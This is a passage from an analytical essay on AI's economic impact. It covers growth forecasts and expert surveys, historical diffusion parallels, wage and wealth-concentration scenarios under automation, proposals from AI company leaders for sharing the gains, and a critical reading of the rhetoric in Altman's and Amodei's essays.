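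Part of recent GDP growth comes from building data centres rather than using them. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The $315 billion increase equals about 1% of American GDP, but it adds less than that to growth because some sites are abroad and GDP excludes imported chips. If 40% of the increase paid for American goods and labour, it would add about 0.4 percentage points to growth.

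That contribution lasts only while investment keeps rising. If the companies invested $725 billion again in 2027, they would add nothing directly to growth that year, and investing less would reduce it. The economist Justin Wolfers calls AI investment one of the main forces driving the American economy, but says all of it so far amounts to only a year or two of GDP growth (*What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, 2026).

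New equipment also raises output per hour. The $725 billion adds at most 0.7% to the American capital stock. If capital earns a third of income, that raises output by about 0.2%, or less after subtracting spending on sites abroad and equipment that wears out. Total factor productivity excludes this effect, so it is a better guide to whether firms are gaining from AI.

Governments have started to plan around the expected gains. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic forecasts for Congress, assumed for the first time that AI would raise productivity. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that if the gains don't arrive, trade barriers and limits on immigration will cost much more than the government expects.

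### Slow diffusion or an early phase?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a long delay between invention and economic output. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the spread of those products through the economy. Methods can improve within months, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations, laws and habits take decades to adapt. In August 2024, for example, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

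Factories took a long time to benefit from electricity. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors drove less than 5% of American factory machinery in 1900 and only about half by 1920. Many owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The biggest gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work.

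Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Companies got more from computers only when they also reorganised work, trained staff and let more people make decisions, as He and colleagues note. The gains eventually arrived in the late 1990s, when information technology added perhaps 0.65 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, according to research cited by Karger and colleagues.

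People who expect faster growth can cite the same history, because large changes also start with a delay. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the pattern a "productivity J-curve". Suppose a firm assigns 5 of its 100 workers to redesign its processes around AI. Its measured output falls by about 5%, because the statistics don't count the value of the redesign work. Measured productivity is therefore too low during the redesign, then jumps once the new processes work.

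The computer boom is only partly encouraging for people who expect explosive growth. It shows that a disappointing decade can precede an acceleration, but that acceleration added at most about one percentage point to growth and faded after about ten years.

AI is probably spreading faster than electric motors did. If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, the Census figures imply that half of American firms will use AI in about three and a half years and 90% in about nine. That is two and a half times as fast as the same method gives for factory electrification between 1900 and 1920. But the comparison favors AI, because a firm may count as a user if a few of its staff consult a chatbot, while an electrified factory had bought and installed machinery.

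National statistics will not soon show whether AI's contribution to productivity growth is rising exponentially or by a constant amount each year. Suppose AI now adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, in line with Korinek and colleagues' estimate. If that contribution doubles every year, it will be 0.8 points in three years and 3.2 in five. If it instead rises by 0.1 points each year, it will be 0.4 points and 0.6 points. The difference after three years, 0.4 points, is smaller than the fall in productivity growth between 2024 and 2025, so it could easily go unnoticed. The difference after five years, 2.6 points, would be obvious.

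Data from inside firms could show sooner whether AI is at the start of a large change or is spreading as slowly as earlier technologies. If a large change is starting, the share of firms reporting higher earnings should begin to rise from 37%, and later adopters should need less than ten months to double their output. People should also be able to check less of AI's work without missing more faults. Productivity should grow faster in industries that use AI heavily, leaving aside those that build or supply data centres. If AI is spreading slowly, models will keep improving without much change in these measures.

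### What five groups of forecasters expect

The most detailed survey of growth forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues questioned 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and participants had to write down their reasons.

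The forecasters made one prediction of American growth based on everything they expected, and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, is as cheap and reliable as they are, and can compress years of research into months or even days. This scenario is close to what the leaders of AI companies predict, though it falls short of the strongest definitions of superintelligence.

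The table gives median forecasts of average yearly GDP growth over five-year periods and combines the two groups of AI experts. The last column shows the range from the median pessimistic forecast (10th percentile) to the median optimistic one (90th).

| Group | 2025–29, overall forecast | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, rapid AI | Range for 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
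| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3 to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5 to 7.1% |

No group's median forecast is near the 10 to 15% Amodei has suggested, even when forecasters assume the AI he describes. The groups' forecasts are also surprisingly close to each other. Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?* says economists and technologists mostly agree once they have to make forecasts, except where their disagreement matters most.

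These numbers are still higher than most official ones. Eight of the nine other forecasts Karger and colleagues list put growth for 2025 to 2029 between 1.9% and 2.1%. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas expect AI to raise growth in GDP per person to 2.1% for ten years, which they call "not trivial but not earth shattering either" (Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*). Charles Jones also expects a modest effect for a decade or two, although he thinks AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly (Conversable Economist (2026)).

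The reason economists gave most often for their forecasts was slow and uneven adoption. They expected the share of American working hours assisted by AI to rise from about 3% in 2024 to 10% in 2030, or to 24% if AI progressed rapidly. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

In the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most tasks, the economists expect labour productivity to grow 1.2 percentage points a year faster than in the slow scenario, which adds up to about 6% after five years. They also expect AI to assist with 16 percentage points more of all working hours. If those additional hours accounted for the whole productivity difference, AI would make each of them about 37% more productive. That is well within the 21 to 56% by which existing AI tools sped up developers in controlled experiments. This is only a rough check, because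 the medians come from separate questions, but it suggests that the economists either expect much better AI to help about as much per hour as those tools did, or did not fully take in the scenario.

The survey has other weaknesses. Only 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues invited completed it, and just two of the 69 economists came from their list of especially prominent ones. The survey's web page displayed past growth rates beside each question, which may have drawn answers towards those rates. Only 27 respondents came from AI companies, too few to show what the industry believes.

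### Do the camps disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham collected published growth forecasts and found that almost all the economists expected growth below 3% a year, while people close to AI companies expected much more, in some cases 30%. He concluded that the two groups disagreed about how good AI would become but largely agreed on what very good AI would do to the economy.

Karger and colleagues tested this conclusion and rejected it. They attributed about 84% of the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 to each economist's own uncertainty, 16% to disagreement about how much growth the same AI would produce, and only 0.3% to disagreement about how fast AI would progress.

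The 0.3% partly reflects who took part in the survey. Suppose one economist gives rapid AI progress a 10% chance and another gives it 30%. Their growth forecasts would differ by 0.2 points if both think rapid progress would add one point to growth, and by three points if both think it would add 15. Most economists in the survey expected a small effect, so their disagreement about AI progress made little difference to their forecasts. It would make a much larger difference among people who expect a very large effect.

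Even so, the survey contradicts Cunningham on an important point. If AI surpasses people at most tasks, the median economist still forecasts growth of about 3.5%, whereas the insiders he lists expect several times that. Better AI would therefore not persuade economists to agree with the insiders unless it also changed economists' view of how economies absorb technology. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, similarly attributes most of the divide to economists' belief that bottlenecks seriously limit growth.

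### Why debate has not brought them together

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts exchanged arguments about the future. Among other things, they estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster began at 5% and the median AI expert at 25%. After the debate, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, while the AI experts' median was still 25%.

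The institute then asked 22 people with opposing views on AI to spend 20 to 80 hours over two months studying each other's arguments. Each had to summarise the other side's case to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either. The exercise was mainly about the risk of catastrophe, so it is indirect evidence about growth, but it rules out the explanation that the two sides disagreed because they had never listened to each other.

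The essay's author, who took the sceptical side in Asterisk's earlier debate on explosive growth, thinks both sides have weak arguments and strong starting beliefs. Probability theory makes the idea precise:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

To move from a 2.5% probability of explosive growth (odds of 1 to 39) to 25% (odds of 1 to 3), a superforecaster would need evidence that is 13 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it is not.

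Economic models provide weaker evidence. Jones and Tonetti's 2026 model, for example, produces growth above 20% under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so it is of little help to a reader who is unsure which assumptions are right.

Historical data support very different starting estimates of the chance of 15% annual growth in world output, depending on the period counted. If an event has not happened in *n* years, a simple rule puts the chance of it happening at least once in the next *m* years at *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). World output has not grown by 15% in any of the past 150 years, so the rule gives a 34% chance that it will do so at least once in the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. Counting the past 10,000 years instead gives less than 1%. The rule is not a sound basis for forecasting growth on its own.

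Different starting beliefs can't fully explain the tournament's results, though. The superforecasters' estimate fell from 5% to 2.5%, which is what evidence that roughly halved the odds would produce. If the AI experts had read the same arguments in the same way, their estimate should have fallen from 25% to 14%, but it didn't change. The two groups therefore seem to have disagreed about what the arguments showed, as well as having different starting beliefs. The superforecasters may also have been influenced by learning how low their peers' estimates were.

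Nobody in the tournament could be proved wrong before 2100, so participants had little reason to give up a view that their colleagues shared. People who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to choose to work on it, so the groups' views would have differed before any debate began.

The forecasts may be a little closer than they look. According to Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, leading growth economists expect the world economy to grow by about 2% a year over the century, and most are 90% sure that the average will be between 1% and 4%. A decade of 15% growth and nine decades of 2% would average about 3.2%, which is within that range, but a second decade of 15% growth would push the average above 4%.

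### Whose forecasts have done better?

The sceptics have done worse at forecasting AI's abilities. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert expected 2030, but it happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

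These mistakes have had little effect on growth forecasts. Karger and colleagues compared their results with those of another panel, surveyed in February 2026, which gave rapid AI progress a higher probability but made almost the same economic forecasts. This makes sense if one believes that adoption, not AI's ability, limits growth. It also means that economists have so far had no reason to doubt their views on the economy because they were wrong about AI.

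AI researchers have a weaker record when they predict AI's effect on jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI has become good at reading many scans, but hospitals still employ radiologists and are often short of them. This is only one example, and nobody has scored the industry's economic predictions as systematically as the institute scores forecasts of AI's abilities.

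Economists have also missed an acceleration caused by technology. In early 1997, the Congressional Budget Office expected the American economy to grow by a little over 2% a year, but it grew by more than 4% a year until 2000. If the economists' 2.5% forecast is too low by the same amount, growth would be about 4.5%, the fastest sustained rate in decades but less than a third of the 15% in the tournament question.

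## Who would share in the abundance

Output could grow by 15% a year without making most people richer if the extra income went to a small number of owners. Households can gain from AI by earning more, owning part of the companies that profit from it, receiving government payments, or paying less for what they buy. Wages currently matter most because most households live mainly on them.

### What sets wages when machines can do most tasks

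Automation can raise wages as long as some tasks still need people. In the earlier example, half of all tasks become free and output quadruples. Because the machines cost nothing, workers receive all of the output, so the average wage also quadruples.

But once machines can do the remaining tasks, no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. If a robot costs $5 an hour and cooks ten times as fast as a person, a human cook can earn at most 50 cents an hour, and less as robots get cheaper. Wages could therefore rise for years and then collapse, even if the technology improves steadily.

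In Anton Korinek and Don Suh's 2024 model of the transition to AGI, wages collapse once machines can do everything that people can. Wages can rise forever if there are always harder tasks that only people can do and automation reaches them slowly enough. But wages can fall well before full automation if firms automate tasks faster than they build the machines to do them, because displaced workers compete for fewer tasks while there are too few machines to raise output much.

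Economists often reply that people will keep some work because of comparative advantage. Suppose a robot can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The robot gives up five reports for every meal it cooks, but the person gives up only half a report. Total output is higher if the person cooks and the robot writes, so both sides can gain from trade. But if the robot costs $5 an hour, it can cook the person's two meals in six minutes for 50 cents, so the person can charge at most 50 cents for an hour's work. People can therefore live on such work only while robots are scarce enough to be expensive.

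In one recent model, trade between people and AI can leave people worse off. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models the two sides as dividing their money between their own products and each other's. If the AI side buys nothing from people, people who keep buying from it eventually run out of money, so they do better to trade only among themselves. If the AI side spends everything on people's products, people who buy only from the AI side end up with half of the money, whereas they would have all of it if they bought only from each other. Buying from the AI side is then worthwhile only if its products are at least twice as good for the price.

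The model leaves out price changes, which in real markets would usually make some trade worthwhile. But it points to a real danger that the owners of AI may want very little that other people can sell.

### Winners and losers in the extreme scenario

Korinek and colleagues modeled the American economy in a period when people still do many tasks. The table compares two of their scenarios for 2030 with an economy without AI.

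| | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share of income (60% without AI) | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labour income | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, electricians and construction workers gain because AI makes the rest of the economy more productive but cannot do their jobs. Managers, professionals, and sales and office workers face lower wages and fewer jobs, and these cognitive occupations earn 31% less in total than they would have without AI. Other workers' total income rises by almost the same amount, so total labour income barely changes.

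Some of the assumptions are pessimistic about workers' prospects, such as that AI creates no new tasks for people in the extreme scenario. Between 1987 and 2017, the American economy created about one new task for every two it automated. Other assumptions are optimistic, such as that a displaced software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. In reality, people who change occupation often take a large pay cut.

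Whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust. If wages adjust immediately, they fall by 42% in cognitive occupations, but unemployment there is only 2.6%. If they adjust very slowly, they end up 2.8% higher than they would have been without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers are unemployed.

Investment matters even more for the average wage, which is 9.7% higher in the extreme scenario than without AI. If investment responds only a third as strongly to higher returns, the average wage is 9.2% lower. If investors supply as much capital as firms want at the usual return, it is 30% higher. The same AI could therefore raise or lower the average wage, depending on how quickly firms can build machines and buildings.

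The economy's total gain in the extreme scenario is nearly three times what cognitive workers lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore these workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. If GDP were $44 trillion, the transfer would be about $4 trillion a year, or $40,000 for each of the roughly 100 million people in cognitive occupations.

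No government has made transfers of that size in response to a new technology. According to the paper, Americans who lost work to Chinese imports mostly went uncompensated. Compensation would also be harder to afford if AI replaced many workers without adding much to output. In one version of the model, GDP rises by 7.2% and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain.

### What stays scarce

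Lower pay could still matter even if most goods became cheap, because some things people buy would stay scarce. AI and robots cannot make more land in the centre of a city, and only a tenth of households can live in the most desirable tenth of neighbourhoods. Human attention is also scarce, because an hour of one-to-one care takes an hour of somebody's time. On average, people cannot receive more of this care than they give.

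A hypothetical household earns $60,000 and spends $24,000 on housing, $12,000 on childcare and other care, and $24,000 on things AI and robots can produce. Even if those things became free, care could get more expensive, because wages in occupations that AI doesn't affect rise by about a third in the extreme scenario. The table also includes an assumed one-third rise in housing costs, and its last column adds the average loss of earnings in cognitive occupations.

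| | Today | AI-made goods are free | Housing and care also cost a third more | Pay also falls by 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $41,400 |
| Housing | $24,000 | $24,000 | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| Care | $12,000 | $12,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| AI-made goods | $24,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Left over | $0 | $24,000 | $12,000 | −$6,600 |

In the last column, the household cannot afford its current home and care, even though 40% of what it used to buy is free.

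Robots that build houses would change this result. Altman's *Moore's Law for Everything* describes robots that build a house from local materials with solar power, so that the house costs little more than renting the robots. If construction made up half of the housing costs of the household in the last column and became free, that household would have $9,400 left over.

Altman's example assumes that people already own the land, but land itself is not especially scarce. Trammell and Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. House buyers pay for the building and for being near other people, and robots can supply only the building.

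The scarcity of human attention might also protect incomes. If people spend a fifth of their income on work that only other people can do, workers receive a fifth of all income. In an American economy ten times as large as today's, the average wage could then more than triple even though labour's share of income fell by two-thirds, provided that customers wanted that much human work.

### Britain's slow wage growth, 1780 to 1840

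Early industrial Britain had a similar mix of cheap and expensive goods. Factories made cotton cloth far cheaper, but food and city housing remained expensive. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Allen called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in the 1840s.

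On these figures, wages fell by about 23% relative to output per worker. In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls by about 25%, but in roughly four years instead of 60.

British workers eventually benefited. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%, so wages recovered more than half of what they had lost relative to output. But someone who started work in 1780 would probably have died before wages began to catch up.

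Historians dispute the details. Gregory Clark's estimates show wages rising sooner, and rapid population growth and the wars with France probably also held living standards down. The record is good evidence that wages can lag behind output for two generations, but weaker evidence that machines alone caused the lag.

In Allen's account, wages recovered because high profits eventually paid for enough machines and factories to raise the demand for workers. This can happen again only if new machines still need people to operate them.

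### Why ownership could become decisive

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth becomes ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In an essay that starts from his argument, Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, think he was wrong about the past, because diminishing returns held down the income from capital while wages rose. They argue that full automation would break this mechanism. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports the view that capital has been a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

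Full automation would remove those diminishing returns, as in the AK model. More capital would then no longer raise wages, and Trammell and Patel expect capital's share of income to rise towards 100%. People's incomes would depend almost entirely on their wealth, which is distributed much less equally than income is now.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022.

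Owning a home would not give people much of a share in the abundance. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, but an ordinary suburban house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. The largest gains may go to young private companies, in which small savers usually cannot invest. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has already risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

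Small differences in returns would also compound. If large investors earned 20% a year and small ones 17%, and both reinvested everything, the ratio of a large fortune to a small one would double in about 27 years and grow almost 13-fold in a century.

Ownership already matters a great deal in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, though the 81% rise in capital income overstates its importance, because much of the rise comes from new capital that someone must first pay for. The net return on capital rises from 6.5% to 8.3%, so a household with $100,000 of savings gains $1,800 a year. A household that loses 31% of the $100,000 it would have earned from cognitive work would need about $1.7 million of savings for the higher return to make up the loss.

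In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would approach 100%. It could get that high only if capital kept earning enough to attract new savings, however much capital already existed. Rapid progress makes this harder because old equipment becomes obsolete sooner. If savers want a 4% return, a machine that loses 10% of its value each year has to earn 14%, and one that loses 40% has to earn 44%. Capital might therefore stop accumulating when its share of income is 60 or 70%.

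Albrecht also objects to the global tax on capital that Trammell and Patel propose, which would be higher for larger fortunes. As long as machines still need workers, a tax that reduces investment also lowers wages, so it could hurt the people it is meant to help. The Anthropic Institute's model supports this point, since the average wage falls when investment responds weakly. But if machines could do everything, wages would no longer depend on how much equipment each worker had, and the objection would be much weaker. Even the intermediate case Albrecht describes would make ownership far more important than it is now.

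The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts the assumption that property law would stay stable in a world where AI does everything, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. Like Altman, he expects people to create new kinds of valued work, but Amodei's reply that AI may replace human thinking in general applies here too.

Thompson's doubt about property law seems more serious. Voters might redistribute wealth long before a few families owned nearly everything. Trammell and Patel think this would be easier than it is today, because governments would no longer need high pay to encourage hard work. But owners with robotic armies might no longer need anyone's consent to keep their wealth.

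### Countries that own little AI capital

Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones, on average, for about 75 years. They have plenty of workers, who become much more productive when companies bring in modern equipment and methods. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop if robots can do the same work anywhere. A factory owner would have little reason to move to Ethiopia for its workers, and each country's income would depend on how much capital it already had.

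Natural resources would help only some countries. They account for about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

The Korea Times opinion article *From AI boom to economic bust* argues that the damage could begin well before full automation. Poor countries have often started to industrialise with simple, repetitive work, which robots and chatbots are now learning to do. Call centres alone employ more than 17 million people worldwide. Africa needs 21 million new jobs a year to keep up with its growing population.

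The same article reports that the World Bank is more hopeful. Its *World Development Report 2026* calls AI "a rare path to greater prosperity" and compares it with mobile phones, which gave poor countries telephone service without landlines. AI could similarly bring medical advice or tutoring to villages with no doctor and few teachers. These services would make people better off even if their country owned no data centres, but people would still need income for food, medicine and imported machines.

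Amodei's dream scenario of 20% growth in poor countries is plausible only in the period before full automation. While factories still need workers, AI could supply the engineering and management skills that poor countries lack, and these countries might catch up faster. Once factories no longer needed workers, investors could build them wherever energy was cheap and property was safe.

Rich countries could afford to help the poorest ones. If rich countries' combined output doubled from roughly $70 trillion to $140 trillion, 1% of the new total would provide about $2,000 a year for each of the roughly 700 million people in the poorest countries, more than double what they typically earn now. But rich countries now give only about 0.3% of their national income in aid. The poorest countries also lack ways to deliver the money. Only 52% of the world's population has any form of social protection,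 according to figures cited in Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026).

### Four proposals for sharing the gains

Leaders of AI companies have proposed several ways to spread the income within the United States. Altman's 2021 plan in *Moore's Law for Everything* is the most specific. Large companies would pay 2.5% of their value each year in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. A national fund would distribute both to every adult.

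Altman valued American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion. At those values, the tax would have raised $2 trillion, or $8,000 for each of 250 million adults. He assumed that both values would double within a decade but that the tax itself would reduce them by 15%, which brought the payment to about $13,500 a year.

His plan would spread ownership as well as income, since a company would hand over more than a fifth of its shares in ten years. But poorer people might have to sell their shares to pay the rent, which would concentrate ownership again. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might eventually have to limit how fast people can spend such assets. They also warn that a land tax cannot raise more than the land earns. If natural resources earn 5% of American income, as they do worldwide, a tax that took all of those earnings would provide only about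 $5,700 per adult.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (first published in April 2026) offers a less detailed list of ideas that it calls "intentionally early and exploratory". It proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI. The fund could pay its returns directly to citizens, including those who own no shares, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The Decoder notes that OpenAI leaves the financing to policymakers and AI companies.

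The financing matters because a useful fund would have to be very large. A fund that paid out 5% of its value each year to 270 million adults would give each of them about $185 for every $1 trillion it held. Matching Altman's $13,500 would take $73 trillion, more than twice America's annual output. Alaska's oil fund, the closest American precedent, holds roughly $110,000 per resident and usually pays each of them between $1,000 and $2,000 a year.

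Anthropic ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At around 5%, the government would give people investment accounts, starting with the young and with workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI, and could fund the accounts partly with shares in AI companies. At 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance and support people who had used up their benefits. If unemployment rose above historical peaks, the government might need new taxes and a basic income, though Anthropic does not yet advocate specific policies for that case.

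Anthropic does not specify an amount per person. Congress has already created a limited version of the accounts, with a $1,000 deposit for American children born from 2025 to 2028. At a 5% return after inflation, the deposit would grow to about $2,400 by the time a child turns 18. Anthropic acknowledges that such accounts grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon.

Unemployment can also be a misleading trigger for a response. In the version of the extreme scenario where wages adjust immediately, overall unemployment is only 3.1%, although wages for cognitive work fall by 42%. Anthropic recommends watching wages and the labour share as well, but its three levels of response depend mainly on unemployment.

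Musk's proposal is the largest and least detailed. On 17 April 2026 he called for "Universal HIGH INCOME" through federal checks and claimed that AI and robots would produce enough to prevent inflation (Davis, 2026, *Elon Musk Lays Out 'the Best Way To Deal With Unemployment'*). He has promoted the idea since late 2023 (International Business Times, *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks*), but he does not appear to have named an amount. Particle.news' *Musk’s ‘Universal High Income’ Idea Draws Fresh Scrutiny Over Funding and Jobs* reports that his ally Peter Diamandis gave $3,000 a month as an example.

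Paying every adult $3,000 a month would cost about $9.7 trillion a year, which is nearly a third of American GDP and more than total federal spending. Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's finance ministry, said the policy would "bankrupt any government that attempts it" (Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*). The objection is fair in today's economy, but after a decade of 15% annual growth, the same payments would be about 8% of GDP.

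Musk's claim about inflation is plausible for goods that robots can make in any quantity. If the government created new money to pay for the checks, people could still bid up the price of housing and other things in fixed supply. Paying for the checks with taxes instead would avoid much of this by reducing what other people could spend.

| Proposal | Mechanism | Rough yearly sum per adult | What the United States has enacted |
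|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2021 | Tax on large companies and land, paid out in shares and cash | $8,000 at 2021 values; $13,500 in Altman's forecast | Nothing |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Public fund that invests in AI and other companies | None given; $185 for each $1 trillion in the fund | Nothing |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Investment accounts, then more income support as unemployment rises | None given | $1,000 accounts for some children, before the proposal |
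| Musk, April 2026 | Federal checks | None given; $36,000 in Diamandis's example | Nothing |

The companies have mostly paid for research and discussion so far. OpenAI awarded grants to 14 independent projects in August, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In May, Straight Arrow's *Elon Musk wants the government to pay you* described Musk's plan as a statement on X with no legislation behind it.

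All four proposals need funding, and taxes on wages would raise less if workers' share of national income fell. Brookings' *Future tax policy* opposes taxes on robots and computing power because they would discourage the investment that produces growth, and favours taxing consumption instead. Americans consume about $21 trillion of goods and services a year, so an extra 10% tax on consumption could raise around $7,800 per adult each year if spending did not fall.

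Consumption taxes are also harder to escape than taxes on capital, because people are less willing to move abroad than to invest there. Trammell and Patel estimate that if investors earned 5% a year and put all new investment in a low-tax country, that country would have twice as much of their capital as a high-tax one after around a decade. At 100% a year, this would happen within a year. They therefore think a capital tax would have to be global, although a country that attracted enough capital might grow too powerful for others to force it to join.

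A consumption tax may not be a permanent answer either. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* argues that AI could erode the tax base in two stages, first by displacing workers and later by absorbing a growing share of resources. If most output went into building more data centres and robots, human consumption would shrink as a share of the economy, and governments would eventually have to tax the machines or their owners.

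## The claim as strategic narrative: what the critical studies show

A promise of abundance for everyone may help a company raise money, hire researchers or win favourable rules long before anyone can check it. Several scholars therefore study the leaders' essays as strategic narratives, meaning accounts of the future that people tell at least partly to gain such benefits. Many of these scholars work in science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other. They explain a good deal about how the essays persuade, but it is less clear that their findings count against the forecasts.

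### The concepts and the method

A sociotechnical imaginary is a widely shared vision of a desirable future achieved through technology, which institutions back and leaders perform in public. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea in 2009 by comparing nuclear policy in the United States and South Korea. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies it to AI companies and points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike governments, are not formally accountable to voters for the futures they promote.

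The sociology of expectations studies how promises about the future affect what people do now. Suppose a laboratory needs $10 billion to find out whether a method works, and investors will pay only if they already think it does. A confident forecast can bring in the money, which attracts researchers, whose early results make the forecast more believable. The forecast has then helped make itself come true. Such promises can also draw money away from better ideas, or lose support when results disappoint.

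Scholars in this field use the term "vanguard vision" for a forecast made by the people closest to a technology. Those people know more than outsiders, so others let them say which futures are possible. Barkett worries that their authority spreads beyond the technical questions they are experts on to social ones.

Critical discourse analysis is a method of close reading. In the linguist Norman Fairclough's version, the analyst describes a text's wording, interprets how people produced it and might read it, and explains it by the social conditions of the time. For example, Altman sums up the progress of AI in *The Intelligence Age* as "deep learning worked". He could have written, just as truthfully, that companies spent billions of dollars on deep learning and that it beat rival methods, which would have reminded readers that people made choices.

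### Four rhetorical moves in two essays

Barkett finds the same four moves in Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000 words), both published in the autumn of 2024.

He calls the first "self-exemption", in which an author rejects the role of prophet and then takes it. Amodei says he is often "turned off" by AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, then forecasts cures for most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Barkett's example from Altman is much weaker, because Altman admits a risk but doesn't disclaim prophecy. He concedes that the story "will not be an entirely positive" one before turning to the tremendous benefits he expects.

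"Teleological naturalization" makes human decisions look like the next stage of history. Altman traces history from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age. He describes humanity learning to "melt sand" and turn it into chips that produce AI, without mentioning who paid for the chips. Amodei argues that basic moral intuitions tend to lead to democracy and the rule of law, and that AI could get humanity there sooner.

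An author using "qualified acknowledgment" admits a problem but barely adjusts the argument. Altman raises job losses, then observes that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, but still says he is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years. Barkett objects that these numbers make the forecast look calculated, although no model produces them.

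The last move is "implicit indispensability". Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and Amodei names Anthropic only twice. But each author describes a future that depends on the technology their company builds, and "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the people building AI. A reader may conclude that the companies are necessary without either author having to say so.

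Barkett argues that two rivals with such different personalities would have written essays that differed more if the moves were only a matter of taste or company strategy. He concludes that the moves come at least partly from the companies' shared position. Both have powerful technology, little regulation and a great deal of money at stake, so they need to justify their authority.

### Would a true forecast have read differently?

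Barkett considers coordination, imitation and shared market pressure as other explanations for the similarity. He should also consider that both men had seen the same evidence, which can lead even competitors to similar conclusions.

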